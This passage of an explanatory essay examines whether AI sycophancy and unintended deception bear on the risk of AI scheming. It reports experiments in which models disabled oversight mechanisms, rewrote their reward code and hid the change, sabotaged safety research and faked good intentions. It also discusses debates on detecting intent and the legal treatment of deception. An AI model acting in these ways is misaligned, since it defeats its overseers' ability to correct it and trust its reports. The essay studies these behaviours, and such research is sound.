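They break the claim that AI systems scheme into smaller ones: that the systems have goals people don't want, pursue them without being told to, know that people would object and so hide what they are doing, and know that they are AI systems and try to influence their own training. They also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. In one well-known experiment, some models disabled an oversight mechanism after being told to achieve a goal "at all costs" and told that nothing else mattered. This shows that they could do it, but it is much weaker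 evidence about whether they would without such a prompt.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute want proper control conditions, fewer anecdotes and no "unwarranted mentalistic language" because they take scheming seriously. Some later experiments do have good controls, such as the one that restarted a coding agent with and without a notice that the automatic check was on. The group's criticism also weakens the selection argument less, since you can count how often people approve of bad work without making any claim about a model's mind.

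### Can unintended deception be catastrophic?

Aidan O'Gara, who has written about deception with Park, discussed this with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research after Apollo published its definition in 2023. O'Gara thought that unintended deception still matters if training consistently produces it. He gave the example of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. He also imagined future models that sincerely believe that having more power is the best way to carry out their designers' wishes. If people give more power to models with that belief, the belief will spread even if it is false.

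O'Gara compared such models to the heads of tobacco companies. Many of them sincerely think their work is justified, so a perfect lie detector would not flag them. People who don't think so are unlikely to get the job.

Hobbhahn replied that it is hard for deception to be unintentional and systematic, survive while people actively look for it, and still cause a catastrophe. A model clever enough to evade oversight might well realise what it was doing, and would then either stop or carry on deliberately. He expected people to notice when honest models had bad beliefs and to give those models less power, as long as the models weren't gaming the selection process. He said he held these views weakly.

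The behaviour Redwood Research describes meets most of Hobbhahn's conditions. It is systematic, and it persisted even though the author looked for it and tried to prevent it. The author also doubts that it is intentional and attributes it to "subconscious" drives, rules of thumb and motivated reasoning. But it hasn't caused a catastrophe, and a frustrated user noticed it.

Hobbhahn expected a model either to stop misleading people or to mislead them deliberately, but motivated reasoning is also possible. A model might keep misleading people because it has convinced itself that its work is good, as DeepSeek may have done when its timing tool gave erratic readings. Hobbhahn's reply is most convincing when a few experts are testing one model and can check its work themselves. It is less convincing in the world Christiano describes, where people looking for deception have to rely on reports produced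 by thousands of systems.

### Is intent a better warning sign?

Tarsney writes that an AI system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He adds in a footnote that internal states could still help predict danger, because a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances. He thinks the philosophical dispute over whether those states are really beliefs and intentions has little bearing on the risk.

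Thormann agrees that such a system would be dangerous but argues that strategic deception is the better warning sign because it raises fewer false alarms. He compares an imaginary System A, which can deceive strategically, with a System B, which misleads people only by reflex or by chance. System A tracks its listener's beliefs and evidence, so it can choose whatever is likely to fool them. If B could adapt to each listener in the same way, it would need internal states that made this possible. Thormann would count those states as g-beliefs and g-desires, so B would be a strategic deceiver too.

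Tarsney and Thormann disagree less than they seem to, since Tarsney is describing what makes a system dangerous and Thormann is describing how to recognise a dangerous system. For the scheming argument, Thormann is probably right. A schemer behaves well while people measure its effects, so those measurements may reveal nothing. Thormann quotes Adam Jermyn's warning that once systems are deceptive enough, we should stop trusting behavioural experiments, whatever they show.

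A test that leaves out system B could miss most of the problem that the selection argument describes. Training can fit a reflex to weaknesses that many people share, much as an advertising slogan can work on millions of people without adapting to any of them. B also only has to fool the people who decide which systems to keep.

Dung offers a way to describe such systems in more detail. Once a system meets his minimal condition for being able to deceive, he rates it on five dimensions:

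- skillfulness, or how likely it is to succeed in deceiving people;
- learning;
- deceptive inclination;
- explicitness, or whether it has explicit internal representations;
- situational awareness, or how much information it has about its own circumstances.

A chatbot with a habit of flattery might score high on skill and inclination but low on explicitness and situational awareness, and that would be enough for the selection argument. A schemer needs a lot of situational awareness, because it has to know that people could retrain it. It probably also needs explicit representations of what those people believe. Yet it might seem to have little inclination to deceive, since it could spend years being honest about everything except its goals. So you can't add the five scores into a single measure of danger. Dung and Thormann agree that strategic deceivers are riskier, but Thormann thinks they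 differ from other deceivers in kind, not just in degree.

### Does sycophancy lead to worse behaviour?

Sycophancy would matter more to the scheming argument if it tended to lead to worse behavior. Anthropic researchers led by Carson Denison tested this in 2024. They trained models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with agreeing with users' politics and moving on to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward. A model trained on the whole series rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials and tried to hide the change in 7 of those. Training models not to be sycophantic made such tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

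So cheating can spread from one task to another, though it rarely did here. The experiment is much weaker evidence about ordinary flattery, because the model had also practised several more serious kinds of cheating, in an order the researchers chose.

Another Anthropic team, led by Monte MacDiarmid, found a stronger effect in 2025, but from reward hacking rather than sycophancy. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training also began to sabotage safety research and fake good intentions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls this "egregious misalignment", but describes it as an easy version of the problem because people could readily verify that the models were misaligned.

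When MacDiarmid et al. told models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other bad behaviour. So what a model learns from cheating seems to depend on whether the cheating breaks a rule. If the same is true of flattery, a model that learns it as ordinary politeness may be less likely to develop worse behaviour than one that learns it as a way to fool raters. This is only a guess, because the experiments were about code.

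Sycophancy and scheming might also share a cause, without one leading to the other. Redwood Research suggests that training rewards many kinds of cheating, and that companies then choose the training methods whose models behave best in use. This favours models that cheat in training but don't show it afterwards, which include schemers but also other kinds of model.

The same post describes dangers that involve no scheming. Models that only seem to do good work are least useful where work is hardest to check, including in much of AI safety research. People may soon have to leave most of that research to AI. If its results look better than they are, developers could build more powerful systems while relying on safety work that wasn't done properly.

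### Better raters or detectors of intent?

If a model flatters people out of habit, developers should change what training rewards. They can hire better-informed raters, give them more time, have them check random pages of a spreadsheet instead of the first few, and penalise errors discovered later. In the calculation about hidden failures, these measures raise either the chance that a failure is caught or the penalty for it.

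Cotra expects measures like these to remove most everyday problems. But a model that is playing the training game will keep playing it under better raters, because it can still score higher by fooling them. In her 2021 post, Cotra says that penalties after the fact might turn Sycophants into Saints or might teach them to cover their tracks, and that it isn't clear how we would tell the difference.

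To find a schemer, you would probably have to look for its intentions directly. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that even much more research into the inner workings of models wouldn't produce a reliable detector, because nobody knows how a model's algorithms relate to its intentions. Even a perfect detector of intent would find nothing in a model that misleads people out of habit.

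Tarsney instead proposes protecting readers with "defensive systems", AI models that add context other models leave out, such as the rival car's better safety award. These could help whatever the cause of a misleading answer. He would also like AI-generated text to come with a record of the model that produced it, the prompt and the full unedited output.

Tarsney thinks that defensive systems might cope even with models more capable than themselves. People are generally easier to lead towards what they would believe after studying the evidence than away from it, and a liar has to keep its story consistent. Developers could also let a defensive system test another model in thousands of invented situations and wipe the model's memory after each one. But Tarsney admits that a misaligned model might need to deceive people only once or twice to gain a decisive advantage.

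| Remedy | If the model flatters out of habit | If it wants approval | If it wants something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better raters and training signals | Should reduce the flattery | Help until it can fool the new raters | Improve its behaviour while it fears correction |
| Defensive systems | Help readers | Help readers | Help when it misleads people, but it may wait |
| A reliable detector of intent | Finds nothing | Could expose it | Could expose it |

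Mistaking a schemer for a habitual flatterer is the more dangerous error. Developers would train away the flattery, see good behaviour and trust the model more. Cotra warns that punishing a failed attempt to seize control could similarly teach a model to be patient. The opposite error can also cause harm, if developers search a model for bad intentions, find none and release it without correcting its habits.

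### Intent and effect in law

Lawmakers use both kinds of test. As Tarsney notes, fraud and slander law normally attributes mental states to the speaker. To prove fraud in the United States, you generally have to show that someone knew a claim was false, or made it recklessly, and meant another person to rely on it. This is close to the intentional definition, although recklessness would also cover a speaker who has no idea whether the claim is true.

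American consumer protection law is closer to the functional definitions. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her choice, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone.

The European Union's AI Act combines the two. It bans certain AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An effect on behaviour can be enough, and according to the Act's preamble the provider needn't intend the harm. But the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have chosen the technique, so it is unclear how the ban would apply to a manipulative tendency that training produced by accident. Praise for a weak essay would rarely cause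 enough harm to fall under the ban.

A shop that used an assistant like the one Liang and colleagues trained could break American consumer law each time the assistant invented a feature that mattered to a customer. To prove fraud, the customer would probably have to find someone at the company who knew what the assistant was saying or didn't care whether it was true.
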